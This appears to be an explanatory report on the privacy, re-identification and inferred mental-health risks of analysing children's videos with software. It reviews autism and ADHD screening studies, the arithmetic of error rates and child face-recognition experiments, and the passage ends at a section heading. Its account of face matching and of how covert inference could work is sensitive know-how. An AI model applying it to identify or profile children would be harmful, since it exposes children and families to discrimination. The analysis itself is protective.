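# Privacy, re-identification and inferred mental-health risks of automatically analysing video recordings of children

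## What is recorded, what software extracts from it, and who could be harmed

Automatic video analysis uses software to measure how people in a recording look, move and sound. It can recognise a particular child by comparing a face, a voice or a way of moving with an earlier sample. It can also estimate whether a child has a condition such as autism, using signs like how long the child takes to turn when a parent calls. An ordinary phone video can be enough for either purpose.

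Most of the health research concerns neurodevelopmental conditions, which appear as a child develops and include autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), intellectual disability and tic disorders such as Tourette syndrome. These differ from mental illnesses such as depression, which can begin at any age and may pass. Disclosure of either can hurt a child, but software that detects one provides no information about the other. Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga (2026), in *Neurodiversity-Aware Multimodal Affective Computing for Neurodevelopmental Assessment*, add that findings about autism, which account for most of the evidence, do not apply unchanged even to other neurodevelopmental conditions.

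### Why people film children for analysis

A trained specialist diagnoses autism by watching the child and scoring their behaviour on a standard instrument, but such specialists are scarce. The median age at diagnosis in the United States is above four years. *ASD-FEAT* (Liaqat, Helvaci and colleagues, 2026) cites a national study in which an average of more than two years passed between a child's first developmental screening and diagnosis. *Automated AI based identification of autism spectrum disorder from home videos* (Kim, Do and colleagues, 2025) puts the wait for an evaluation at large South Korean hospitals at one to two years. These delays matter because support seems to help most when it starts early. A phone video takes a family a few minutes to record, and it shows the child at home, where young children are more likely to behave as they usually do.

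*Open video data sharing in developmental science and clinical practice* (Marschik, Kulvicius and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case for babies. In an established method, trained assessors watch three minutes of an infant's spontaneous movements to identify a raised risk of cerebral palsy in the first months of life. According to the paper, researchers want to pool such recordings because no single hospital sees enough infants with each condition to train assessors or software.

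The promised benefit of the newer autism tools, shorter waits for families, is still mostly unproven. The studies behind them measured how well software sorts children whom clinicians had already assessed, but did not measure waiting times. In *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video*, Li, Ruan and colleagues (2026) name as a next step studies in which clinicians act on the software's output.

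### One video, from phone to result

In this invented example of what happens to a recording, a father films his four-year-old daughter in the living room for two minutes because the hospital where she is on a waiting list has asked for a clip. He calls her name, claps for her to copy him and rolls her a ball. Her older brother plays in the background. The three tasks are the ones Kim and colleagues set for parents, and every later step in the example corresponds to one in a published system.

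The phone produces a video file with sound, usually stamped with the time and sometimes with the location. Once the father sends it through the hospital's app, the hospital and any company that rents it computing space each hold a copy. *Fine-tuning a multimodal large language model for clinician-grade autism behavioral scoring* (Honarmand, Azizian and colleagues, 2026), for example, used Google's cloud, in an area that Stanford University maintains under US health-privacy rules. The phone may also have sent a backup elsewhere.

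Software then finds the people and objects in each frame and draws a box around each one. Kim and colleagues used the overlap between the boxes for child, parent and ball to work out who had the ball. In the invented clip, the software also draws a box around the brother, although nobody set out to analyse him.

Inside the boxes, the software marks landmarks, which are fixed points such as a wrist or the corner of an eye. Kim and colleagues tracked 17 points on the body. Tracking such points over time produces skeleton data, a moving stick figure without the picture. Two minutes of video at 30 frames a second contain 3,600 frames, so 17 points with two coordinates each produce 122,400 numbers for the girl alone. Other systems capture finer detail. Liaqat and colleagues extracted 68 points on the face and 56 around the eyes, and Lakkapragada and colleagues (2022), in *The Classification of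 Abnormal Hand Movement to Aid in Autism Detection*, used a tool that marks 21 points on each hand.

These positions become measurements that a clinician would recognise. Kim and colleagues drew a line through the nose at right angles to the line between the ears, and took it as the direction of the child's gaze. They timed how long the child took to respond to a call. They also measured the parent's behaviour, counting the seconds in which the parent's wrist lay inside the child's box as a sign that the parent was touching the child to keep the task going.

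Speech-to-text software turns the soundtrack into a transcript, which Kim and colleagues searched to find the child's replies and count how many times the parent called. Liaqat and colleagues extracted mel-spectrograms, which are tables of the sound's energy at each pitch over time. These preserve tone and rhythm, which a transcript loses. A neural network can also reduce a clip, a face or a voice to an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar inputs. A computer can compare two embeddings almost instantly, although a person cannot read them.

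Whoever runs the software holds all these records, and the father may never see them. In the last step, the software turns the records into an estimate. Kim and colleagues' classifier combined the measurements with the child's age and sex to give a probability of autism, and the whole process took about 14 seconds per video with freely available models. More recent systems use a vision-language model, a general AI model that takes images or video and answers questions about them in words. Honarmand and colleagues trained one to score 30 behaviours per clip. In the service they envisage, a second program converts the scores into a risk score, which is used to assign the child to ordinary scheduling or faster human review. Li and colleagues instead have the model fill in a table of timed events, such as the child's name being called twice without the child turning their head. Fixed arithmetic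 then converts the table into low, intermediate or high risk.

The result is inferred health data, which is a statement about the child's condition that software has derived from other information. It did not exist when the father made the recording, and it counts as inferred health data even if it is wrong.

Research groups differ in what they then store and share. Li and colleagues treat their recordings as identifiable and do not distribute them. Liaqat and colleagues also withhold the video, but they publicly release the landmarks, gaze directions, spectrograms and embeddings, together with each child's diagnostic outcome. If the father in the invented case and the hospital both deleted their copies of the clip, any derived files that others had downloaded would still exist.

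### Four hazards

The first danger is re-identification, which means linking a recording, or data derived from it, back to a particular child after names have been removed. This can happen even when the data doesn't include a face. *Unlocking Multi-Site Clinical Data* (2026), a proposal for clinics to train autism software jointly, treats skeleton data as a first layer of privacy because it filters out identifying traits. *MIRAGE* (2026), a paper on disguising skeleton data, reports that an attacker who knows the disguising method and trains a recognition model on data disguised in the same way can still identify people. The *MIRAGE* result deserves more weight because it comes from an attempted attack, although the attack was on general datasets of human movement, not clinical recordings of children.

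Software may also infer a condition. The system of Li and colleagues assigns a child a risk category for autism from three to six minutes of video of free play at home, with no test or prompts. Those parents had agreed in writing to AI analysis, but the technique would work without their agreement. Lawyers call this kind of automated evaluation profiling, and it can mislead even when every measurement is right. Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga argue that differing from the average is not in itself evidence of a problem. Repetitive movement helps some autistic people regulate themselves, and a child who has learned to hide autistic traits may look typical without being any better off.

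Continuous recording can reveal more about a household than a single clip. LENA, a system that Liaqat and colleagues mention, analyses long sound recordings made at home to measure how much a child vocalises and how often speakers take turns. Researchers want these recordings to study speech, but the microphone also picks up visitors, quarrels and the family's daily routine.

Finally, somebody may use the data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for, which is called secondary use. Of the 595 videos that Honarmand and colleagues assembled to train and test their model, 199 were public YouTube clips, which people had posted for others to watch.

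Re-identification and mental-health inference often cause harm only in combination. A risk score without a name harms no particular child until someone links it to one. Someone could also start with a named birthday video, which may reveal little about the child's health until they run a classifier over it.

### Why the setting matters

The father's clip is harmless when a paediatrician watches it but could be harmful if an insurer does. The best-known explanation of this difference comes from the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum, who argued that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from, a standard she called contextual integrity. Her paper *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) was about public surveillance, where the usual theories of privacy gave people little protection because anyone could see them anyway.

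Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes any flow of information by five parameters: the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the condition on which it moves, which she calls the transmission principle. In the invented case, a father sends a hospital information about his daughter's development, with a parent's consent and in medical confidence. If the same video went instead to a private school choosing its pupils, the flow would break the norms of medicine. The theory also explains why a camera in a park differs from a passer-by, since people can look back at a passer-by but cannot see who is behind the camera.

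A flow of information that departs from existing norms is not necessarily wrong. The guide by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context*, distinguishes flows that conform to existing norms, flows that depart from them, and flows that no norm yet covers. The last two need a further judgement about who gains and loses, wider moral and political principles, and the purposes of the setting. Nissenbaum's medical example is a patient who lies to doctors or avoids them for fear of where the information will go. Similarly, a parent who feared that a clip might reach the school might not send it, and the child would then lose the chance of an earlier diagnosis.

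Video analysis is hard for this theory to handle, as Nissenbaum partly foresaw. She describes a "data food chain" in which people derive higher-order data from lower-order data, and she doubts that the norms for the lower kind always suffice for the higher. The familiar norms for sharing home videos, for example, did not develop to cover autism risk scores. A table of joint positions looks much like raw signals such as mouse clicks or bare location coordinates. Nissenbaum finds such signals even harder to deal with, because they seem to have no meaning and so fall outside the norms altogether.

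Nissenbaum's theory gives established norms the benefit of the doubt. She concedes that critics may think this naive, because norms can simply reflect what suits the powerful. Another difficulty is that none of the theory's five parameters covers how the recipient uses the information. If the hospital kept the girl's clip and later trained a commercial product on it, the clip would have no new recipient, yet many parents would object. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged adding a sixth parameter for use, and Nissenbaum writes that she is increasingly persuaded.

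### What is particular to children

A four-year-old cannot give legal consent, so a parent gives it for her. The parent usually wants what is best for the child, but a parent who has waited a year for an appointment also has a strong reason to agree, and the child bears any later consequences of the record.

That record can outlast childhood. The infants in *ASD-FEAT* were filmed in play sessions between 2009 and 2019, with their parents' informed consent. The derived data were published in 2026, when a baby who was six months old in 2009 would have been about seventeen. Marschik and colleagues point out that those who recorded children before the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018 could not foresee every later demand for sharing, and may have missed the chance to ask the families about sharing.

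Children also rarely appear alone in these recordings. In *ASD-FEAT*, a second camera filmed the adult's face during play sessions. Many of the infants were in the study because a brother or sister was autistic, so re-identifying one of them would also reveal something about a sibling who was never filmed. In a nursery or classroom, the camera also records other children, whose parents may not have consented. Home recordings show the rooms, and *Unlocking Multi-Site Clinical Data* lists home surroundings, along with faces, among the things that make raw video identifiable.

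### How to read the error rates

Sensitivity is the share of affected children whom a health test flags, and specificity is the share of unaffected children whom it leaves unflagged. Li and colleagues report a sensitivity of 63.9% and a specificity of 94.6%, which means their software flagged roughly two in three of the autistic children and wrongly flagged about one in nineteen of the others. Both figures depend on where the developers set the cut-off. A lower cut-off on the same scores could have flagged about 86% of the autistic children, but also about 38% of the others.

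A parent whose child has been flagged also needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged children who have the condition. It depends heavily on how common the condition is in the group tested. Twelve of the 43 clips that Li and colleagues tested showed autistic children, and in one run eight of the ten flags were correct. About one in 31 US children is autistic. Among 10,000 US children, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 206 correct flags and 523 false ones, so fewer than three in ten flags would be correct.

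A recognition system's true accept rate is the share of pairs of images of the same person that it matches, and its false accept rate is the share of pairs of images of different people that it wrongly matches. Loosening the match threshold raises both rates. Even a very low false accept rate can produce several wrong matches, because one search involves many comparisons. At a rate of one in 10,000, a search for one girl's face among 100,000 other children would return about ten wrong matches, each of which could attach her risk score to another child.

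## Diagnostic studies: what software can infer about a child's health

Diagnostic studies compare the software's estimates with clinicians' independent diagnoses. In the strongest recent work on autism, software flags about 60% to 90% of the autistic children and wrongly flags about 5% to 20% of the others. The autism studies analyse how a child behaves over a period of time, unlike the retracted papers that claimed to detect autism from a photograph of a face. There is much less evidence on ADHD, and neither the autism nor the ADHD results apply to anxiety or depression.

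### Autism in clinic recordings

SenseToKnow is a tablet app from Duke University that shows a toddler short films and records the child's reactions. *Early detection of autism using digital behavioral phenotyping* (Perochon, Di Martino and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 475 children aged 17 to 36 months during routine check-ups at four clinics. Each child sat on a parent's lap about 60 centimetres from the tablet. While the films played, an examiner standing behind the child called their name three times at set moments. The child then popped bubbles on the screen. The session took about ten minutes, and the software reduced it to 23 measurements, including how long the child looked at people and how quickly the child turned when called.

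Psychologists who did not know the app's results assessed only the children who had failed a parent questionnaire or whose parents or doctor had concerns. The researchers checked the other children's medical records up to the age of four. An autistic child whom nobody worried about could therefore count as typically developing.

The app flagged 43 of the 49 autistic children, a sensitivity of 87.8%. It left 265 of the 328 typically developing children unflagged, a specificity of 80.8%. Those figures leave out 98 children with other developmental or language delays. When the researchers counted these children as non-autistic, sensitivity was 81.6% and specificity 80.5%. In an earlier study of more than 25,000 children in primary care, the parent questionnaire flagged only 39% of autistic children, but it wrongly flagged just 5% of the others.

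Perochon and colleagues repeatedly trained the model on four fifths of the children and tested it on the remaining fifth, so it never scored a child it had been trained on. But every child came from the same few clinics, and the researchers call for a test on an independent sample. The app wrongly flagged 13 of the 28 typically developing Black children, a specificity of 53.6%, compared with 82.7% for white children. The size of that gap is uncertain because the group was so small, but the overall specificity is still a poor guide for a Black family.

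*Video-audio neural network ensemble for comprehensive screening of autism spectrum disorder* (Natraj, Kojovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a University of Geneva system that analyses recordings of the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS), the standard assessment in which an examiner plays with a child to prompt social behaviour. The team trained the system on 80 children aged one to five and tested it on 80 others, half of them autistic. It flagged 31 of the 40 autistic children (77.5%) and wrongly flagged 5 of the 40 non-autistic children, a specificity of 87.5%.

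The Geneva system matters for privacy because it worked with so little information about the child. Its video network, given only stick figures on a black background, reached a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 85% by itself. Its audio network did nearly as well on the unedited soundtrack, although the child's voice fills only 5% to 8% of such a session. Natraj and colleagues suspect that the audio network also picked up the examiner's tone of voice and the noise of repetitive play, such as a child repeatedly banging a toy. If so, a recording could still suggest a diagnosis after the child's face and voice were removed.

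The Geneva researchers compared autistic children with children who had no developmental delay and no autistic parent or sibling. Clinicians have the harder task of telling autism apart from other conditions. Kamal, Hatvani and colleagues (2026) came closer to that task in *A naturalistic, non-invasive method for capturing biometric data during autism evaluations*, because their non-autistic group included children with ADHD, intellectual disability and fragile X syndrome, a genetic condition that often affects development. They used a camera in the examiner's glasses to record ADOS sessions with 546 children aged 2 to 12 in the United States and Qatar.

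Recordings of 458 children were good enough to analyse. Among the 338 children used to develop the model, sensitivity and specificity were both 77.8%. Among the 120 set aside for a final test, sensitivity fell to 62.3%, while specificity was 81.4%. In the development group, the software correctly left 86% of typically developing children unflagged, but only 53% of children with a condition other than autism. Some of the researchers work for Argus Cognitive, which develops the software.

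### Autism in home videos

Home videos are closer to what an outsider could obtain. Honarmand and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 99 videos, 49 of them of autistic children. The unmodified model flagged 16 of the 49. After the researchers trained it on 400 videos that clinicians had scored, it flagged 31, but it also wrongly flagged 10 of the 50 other children, up from 6.

The researchers trained the model only on individual behaviours, such as imitation and joint attention (when a child and an adult attend to the same thing). They gave it no diagnoses to learn from, yet its diagnoses improved. A developer building a tool to score play could therefore end up with one that detects autism. The trained model's diagnoses were right 71.7% of the time, compared with 69.7% for diagnoses based on clinicians' own scoring of the same clips. This suggests that having only a minute or so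 of video may limit accuracy as much as the software does.

The researchers did better when they passed the model's 30 behaviour scores to a conventional classifier. The classifier was right for 76.8% of the children, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.86. The AUC is the chance that software gives a randomly chosen autistic child a higher score than a randomly chosen child who is not autistic, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.85 on 43 clips of free play without training a model.

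They also sent the same videos repeatedly to Gemini, a general model, at the setting meant to remove randomness, and between 16% and 37% of the clips changed label from one run to the next. This happens because of how the provider's servers process requests, so a customer cannot fix it. When the researchers asked only for a verdict, the model labelled 60.5% of the clips correctly in all three runs, and it flagged 9 of the 31 typically developing children every time. When they used their table of events and fixed arithmetic, the share labelled correctly in all three runs rose to 74.4%, and no typically developing child was flagged every time. Somebody who casually uploads a stranger's clip to a chatbot is using something much closer to the first method.

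Performance has also dropped in tests on outside data. Kim and colleagues' system had an AUC of 0.83 on the 510 children in its main study, but Li and colleagues note that this fell to 0.73 on an external group. Honarmand and colleagues cite a higher figure of 0.94 for a tool that combined mobile recordings with other screening measures to identify high-risk children among 1,242. The review *Artificial intelligence for autism spectrum disorder* lists limited external validation, unbalanced datasets and overfitting as recurring weaknesses in this field. An overfitted model has learned quirks of its training data that do not hold elsewhere.

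| Study | Recording | Children behind the figures | Sensitivity | Specificity | Separate test group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perochon and colleagues | Tablet films in clinics | 377 | 87.8% | 80.8% | No |
| Natraj and colleagues | ADOS sessions | 80 | 77.5% | 87.5% | Yes |
| Kamal and colleagues | ADOS sessions | 120 | 62.3% | 81.4% | Yes, from the same sites |
| Honarmand and colleagues | Home and YouTube clips | 99 | 63.3% | 80.0% | Yes |
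| Li and colleagues | Free play at home | 43 | 63.9% | 94.6% | Yes; no model training |

The three studies from 2026 each missed more than a third of the autistic children. The study with the highest sensitivity was the only one without a separate test group, so its testing method may explain part of its lead. The toddlers in that study also watched films designed to bring out signs of autism, which is an advantage over a home video.

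### ADHD, anxiety and other conditions

Studies of ADHD mostly measure how much a child moves. In *Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder assessment through objective measures*, a clinician wore a camera during a short, partly scripted interaction, and software tracked the child's head, arms and legs. It distinguished children with ADHD from typically developing children with 81.8% accuracy and an AUC of 0.85. The researchers observed each child once, and they describe the result as a difference between groups.

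In *Leveraging point-of-view camera and MediaPipe for objective hyperactivity assessment in preschool ADHD*, Kayış and Gedizlioğlu (2026) had a teacher wear a camera in a classroom while telling a three-minute story to each of 51 children aged four to five. They aimed to identify children at risk of hyperactivity, which is easier than diagnosing ADHD. The study is small, but it shows that this kind of measurement requires no clinic or unusual equipment.

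Telling ADHD and autism apart is harder than telling either from typical development. In a study by Kamal and colleagues, the software wrongly flagged as autistic about seven of the 17 children who had ADHD but not autism. It also flagged about half of the non-autistic children with intellectual disability or developmental delay. An autism flag from such software may therefore mean only that a child's development differs in some way. An outsider who saw the flag would still learn something about the child's health, but could easily name the wrong condition.

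Anxiety and depression depend partly on what a child feels, and a child may hide them or show them only in some situations. Li and colleagues cite audits in which general models could recognise activities but failed to detect anxiety. Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga warn against reading a brief facial movement as a direct sign of emotion unless a study has confirmed the link for that population and task. The same caution applies to software that is said to detect emotions in classrooms. Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga also call for separate studies of intellectual disability, developmental language disorder and tic disorders.

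### How often a flag is right

To see which changes to a test would make its flags more reliable, suppose that 3% of 10,000 children are autistic. Suppose also that the test has a sensitivity and specificity of 85%, which is a little better than most published results.

Of the 300 autistic children, the test flags 255 and misses 45. Of the 9,700 others, it correctly leaves 8,245 alone and flags 1,455. That makes 1,710 flags, of which 255 are right, so the positive predictive value is about 15%. As a formula, with all quantities written as fractions:

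positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The share of flagged children who are autistic is therefore 0.0255 ÷ (0.0255 + 0.1455), or 14.9%. In a study where half of the children are autistic, as in Geneva, the same test would have a share of 85%. A parent who read only the study could badly overestimate the chance that a flagged child is autistic.

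For a rare condition, better specificity raises the share of flags that are right far more than better sensitivity does. If the imaginary test had a specificity of 95%, it would wrongly flag 485 children instead of 1,455, and about 34% of its flags would be right. Raising the sensitivity to 95% instead would increase that share only to about 16%.

The Duke study shows the same effect in real data. Among the autistic and typically developing children in the study, 40.6% of those the app flagged were autistic. Perochon and colleagues recalculated this figure for a population in which about 2% of children are autistic, and it fell to 8.8%. Adding the parent questionnaire to the app raised the two figures to 63.4% for the study and 19.7% for the wider population.

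A low figure is tolerable in screening, since a flag leads only to a fuller assessment. But it still causes harm where specialists are scarce. In the imaginary example, 1,455 families would join the waiting list unnecessarily, and autistic children would wait behind some of them.

### Why a wrong inference can still do harm

A flag can reveal a lot about a child even though 85% of flagged children are not autistic. In the same example, only 45 of the 8,290 unflagged children are autistic, or about 0.5%, so a flagged child is about 27 times as likely to be autistic as an unflagged one. An insurer or selective school that wanted to avoid autistic children could exclude 85% of them by turning away every flagged child. It would also turn away 1,455 children who are not autistic, but it might not care, because those mistakes would do it little harm.

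Those children would suffer the usual consequences of a leaked diagnosis without having been diagnosed. They would also be harder to defend, because a family can ask a clinic to correct a medical record but cannot challenge a score it does not know exists. If the family did find out, it would have to prove that the child does not have the condition, which could mean a long wait for an assessment that nobody otherwise thought necessary.

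A false all-clear from an app can also do harm, because a parent who receives one may stop looking for help. In the 2026 studies, more than a third of autistic children were wrongly cleared. False flags also differed by race in the Duke study. If that gap held in wider use, a typically developing Black child would be more than twice as likely as a typically developing white child to be falsely flagged.

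### From the clinic to a found video

Someone who secretly analyses a stranger's video cannot count on the accuracy of a clinical study. In a clinic, the examiner creates situations in which signs of autism show. A birthday video may never show anyone calling the child's name, in which case the child's failure to turn is not a sign of autism. Li and colleagues' system therefore counts a missing response only when an adult has visibly tried to get one. They also gave the software each child's age in months, which a stranger might have to guess. Age matters because playing alone, for example, is typical until about three and a half.

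Researchers also select their recordings or control how they are made. Kamal and colleagues excluded 16% of the children they had enrolled because the video or sound was not good enough. *Ensemble Modeling of Multiple Physical Indicators to Dynamically Phenotype Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Huynh, Kline and colleagues, 2025) started with more than 3,000 videos that families had made with a phone game, and kept 688 that were rich in usable signals. In *Digital phenotyping captures autism-associated behaviors in preschool- and school-age autistic children*, a later study of the SenseToKnow app, a trained assistant supervised the children in a laboratory.

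Honarmand and colleagues came closest to a test on found video, with 29 YouTube clips among their 99 test videos. However, the researchers had selected those clips as suitable, and a parent who posts a video about a child's autism may well choose one with clear signs. An ordinary clip of a child whose health nobody has mentioned would probably be harder to judge.

These obstacles make covert inference less accurate, but not safe for the child. Someone with access to a family's account could analyse dozens of clips instead of one and combine the results with what the parents have written. A person acting in secret also has no duty to test the software before using it.

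### General models and everyday video

General vision-language models lower the skill that such a person needs, since anyone can upload a video and type a question. In *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested these models on 508 videos that 58 Chinese adults had posted on social media, asking them to infer each person's gender, age group, education, marital status, income, location and occupation. The study is only indirect evidence about the risk here, because it did not include children or test for health attributes.

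Its best results are less alarming than they look, because the models could answer "unknown" and the accuracy covers only the cases in which they gave an answer. The researchers report peak accuracies of 91.67% for gender, 88.42% for age group and 76.86% for occupation, compared with 67.07%, 55.69% and 29.88% for human raters. The occupation figure comes from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which declined to answer 96.5% of the time, so it named the right occupation in only about 2.7% of all cases. The paper is also inconsistent, because its main results table lists an accuracy of 45% and an abstention rate of 84.71% for the same model with the same kind of input.

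The human raters could also answer "unknown", but they almost never did except for location, so the comparison is between a model that answered only when it was confident and people who nearly always guessed. A fairer comparison is with Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Plus, which named an occupation for more than 90% of the videos. It was right for about 32% of all the videos, barely ahead of the human raters' 30%. The description "superhuman" fits the models' results on the videos they answered, but much less clearly fits everyday video as a whole.

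Abstention is less reassuring for privacy than it is for the comparison with people. Someone searching a million videos could ignore all the unanswered ones, and 3.5% of a million is still 35,000. Zhang and colleagues also found that accuracy rose from about 12% in the videos that showed people least to about 39% in those that showed them most. Parents who film a child usually keep the child in view.

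The models' explanations were unreliable. When the researchers blotted out objects that the models had cited as evidence, some of those objects, mobile phones in particular, turned out to have been making the answers worse. A plausible list of reasons could therefore lead a reader to trust a wrong inference. Stronger models have since replaced all those in the study, so its figures don't show how accurate current models can be or how often they would decline to answer.

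*Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) introduces NEST, a Stanford University benchmark that tests newer models on videos of young children. It contains 14,024 questions about 1,208 clips, each about 12 seconds long, of children with adults or other children in homes, laboratories and classrooms. The questions cover context, such as a person's age or the main activity; behaviour, such as whether two people are looking at the same object; and interaction between people, such as why a child reached for a toy.

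| Questions (public part of NEST) | People | Qwen3.5 27B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 82.1% | 88.5% | 82.6% |
| Behaviour | 92.4% | 73.7% | 69.3% |
| Interaction | 86.5% | 65.8% | 68.4% |

The best model overall, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B, beat people on context but fell well behind them on behaviour and interaction. On whether two people were sharing attention, people were right 93% of the time and the model 62%. The models also did worse on brief actions, with a median accuracy of about 44% for actions under a second and about 60% for those of five seconds or more. Clinicians look for shared attention and quick responses, among other things, when they assess autism, so these results help to explain why a general model that hasn't been trained for the task does poorly at it. *Eyes on VLM* (Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in locating exactly where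 a person is looking, although general models came much closer to specialised software at judging whether two people were looking at each other.

NEST does not test whether a model can infer a health condition, so a low score does not rule that out. The two commercial models in the test, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, are small versions, and stronger ones were already available when the paper appeared. After training on 485 clips, a smaller Qwen model covered 23% of the details in the human descriptions, up from 11%. The models' strength on context also matters, because a model that can judge ages and settings can pick out the children in a large collection of videos and report where they are.

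Huynh and colleagues treated part of their material as too sensitive to share. One of their three sources was a private collection from a parent-coaching programme called FIND, whose families had consented to research under the programme's own rules. The researchers published no videos, questions, labels or descriptive data from this collection. They also did not run commercial models on its clips, because that would have meant sending the recordings to another company. For the other two sources, they released questions and labels but no videos. About 87% of the benchmark is therefore public, but outsiders cannot check the results on the FIND clips without the programme's permission.

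### The objection that classifiers measure distance from a norm

Better accuracy would not answer every criticism of these tools. A classifier learns from children with a diagnosis and children without one, so anything that sets a child apart from the typical group can become a sign of the condition. Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga call treating such differences as proof of a problem "normative bias". Equalising error rates between boys and girls, or between ethnic groups, would not remove this bias, because the software could still rank children by how closely they resemble their typical peers.

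The system built by Li and colleagues weights each behaviour by how strongly it points to autism, and it places a child in its highest category, high risk, when the total reaches 1.8. A single clearly visible repetitive movement, such as hand-flapping, has a weight of 1.838, so it is enough to put a child in that category even if it calms the child and bothers nobody.

Clinicians reply that families need an answer. Diagnosis has always involved comparing a child with others of the same age, and in many places it is how families get support. A screening tool also does not settle the diagnosis. Li and colleagues intend theirs for children who have already been flagged by a parent questionnaire and are waiting for an evaluation. The clinician who evaluates them can take a history and ask how the child copes with everyday life, which the video does not show. Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga accept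 much of this. They do not deny that disability is real or propose to replace diagnosis, and they have no objection to using population data as long as difference does not automatically count as impairment.

The reply is convincing only when a clinician follows up on the software's flag. A school or insurer that ran the same software on a video it found would learn only how far the child differed from the norm, and might not seek more information. The objection is therefore strongest against uses that families have not agreed to.

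Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga propose comparing a child's behaviour with the same child's earlier behaviour as well as with other children's, but they have not tested this design on children. It would require recording the child repeatedly and keeping the results for months or years. This is hard to reconcile with data minimisation, which they also name as a requirement for such systems.

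## Recognition experiments: identifying a child by face or movement

Recognition experiments measure how well software can link an unnamed recording to a particular child, usually by testing whether it can match two recordings of the same person. Software now matches the faces of school-age children well, even across several years, but does much less well with babies. Movement can also identify people, but most of the evidence comes from virtual-reality games and very little of it concerns children.

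### How software matches two faces

The software first finds the face in each picture, straightens it and scales it to a standard size. Hossain and Schuckers (2026), in *Mitigating Longitudinal Performance Degradation in Child Face Recognition Using Synthetic Data*, scaled each face to 112 by 112 pixels and used a neural network called MagFace to turn it into an embedding of 512 numbers. Developers train such a network on pictures of many people until it produces similar embeddings for pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for pictures of different people. The network can then compare faces that were not in its training data, so an attacker needs only one named picture of a child.

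The next step is a similarity score. Software usually treats the two embeddings, a and b, as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The operator sets a threshold, and the software reports a match whenever the score is above it.

*Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition and the Impact of Underlying Age* (Singh, Bahmani and Schuckers, 2024) reports that MagFace had a false accept rate of 0.1% and a true accept rate of 95.5% at a threshold of 0.45. Raising the threshold to 0.56 cut the false accept rate to 0.01%, but the true accept rate fell to 82.3%.

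### Babies and toddlers

A baby's face changes quickly, and babies look more alike than older children do. Hossain, Sumi and Schuckers (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition for Infants and Toddlers*, photographed 30 children under three in seven sessions over about two years. They used a handheld camera and took pictures even when a child was crying. MagFace did best of the four networks they tested. The table gives MagFace's true accept rates at a false accept rate of 0.1%.

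| Age at first photograph | Second photograph 0–4 months later | 8–12 months later | 20–24 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 months | 30.7% | 25.3% | 14.9% |
| 1–1.5 years | 43.3% | 41.0% | 29.5% |
| 2–2.5 years | 58.4% | 58.5% | 46.1% |
| 2.5–3 years | 64.7% | 64.1% | 51.1% |

The 30 children were spread over six age groups, an average of five per group, so one unusual child could noticeably shift a group's figure. The overall pattern is more reliable, because all four networks did better with older children and worse after longer gaps.

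When both photographs came from the same visit, however, every network had a true accept rate above 90%. Hossain and colleagues think this is because pictures taken moments apart are nearly identical. The changes in a baby's face as it grows therefore offer little protection on the day of filming. If a parent sends a hospital a clip and posts a photograph taken the same afternoon, the two may be easy to match.

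Better software may also reduce the effect of growth. The researchers trained an extra network to ignore differences between sessions, and the true accept rate for the oldest group after 20 to 24 months rose from 51.1% to 63.6%. They tested this on only a fifth of the children, at most six, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

### School-age children

Recognition works far better from about the age of three. Singh and colleagues used photographs of 330 children aged 3 to 18, taken at school every six months over eight years. At a false accept rate of 0.1%, MagFace correctly matched 98.5% of genuine pairs taken up to two years apart. The rate was 95.7% for gaps of two and a half to four years, 87.2% for gaps of four and a half to six, and 71.3% for gaps of six and a half to eight.

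The last figure is the least certain because it is a simple average of five age groups, one of which had only four children left. Children first photographed at ages three to five had a true accept rate of 63.1% after the longest gap, compared with 80.2% for those first photographed between five and a half and seven. But the rate for the next older group was 65.6%, so the results do not show that older children are always easier to recognise later.

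These results are much better than earlier ones. *Longitudinal Study of Child Face Recognition* (2017) tested two systems on 919 children aged 2 to 18. Combining the systems gave a true accept rate of 90.2% after one year and 73.3% after three. In the 2024 study, accuracy fell to a similar level only after more than six years. Some of the improvement may be due to the photographs, since Singh and colleagues used consistent indoor lighting and excluded very blurry pictures and difficult poses. A child running around a living room would be harder to match.

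Hossain and Schuckers then tried to make MagFace better at recognising children as they grow. They used the same collection of school photographs, mostly of children aged 4 to 14, with gaps of up to three years between photographs of the same child. They reported the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of same-person pairs the software wrongly rejects equals the share of different-person pairs it wrongly accepts. A lower rate is better, and 50% is no better than guessing.

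The unmodified network had an equal error rate of 1.18% after six months and 2.49% after three years. Further training on real photographs of children reduced these rates to 0.73% and 1.83%, and adding 3,500 computer-generated faces reduced them to 0.07% and 0.98%. The test children were not in the training data, so an attacker could make the same improvement without extra pictures of the child they were looking for. However, the training and test photographs came from the same classrooms and camera set-up, so the network may partly have adapted to those conditions.

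The invented girl was four when her father filmed her. If the clip showed her face clearly, the 2024 results suggest that software could probably still match it to a good photograph taken when she was eight. A match to a photograph taken when she was eleven or twelve would be much less certain. But growing older protects a child very little if the family has posted named pictures at every age, because an attacker only has to match the clip to the picture taken closest to it in time.

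### Matching a pair and searching a crowd

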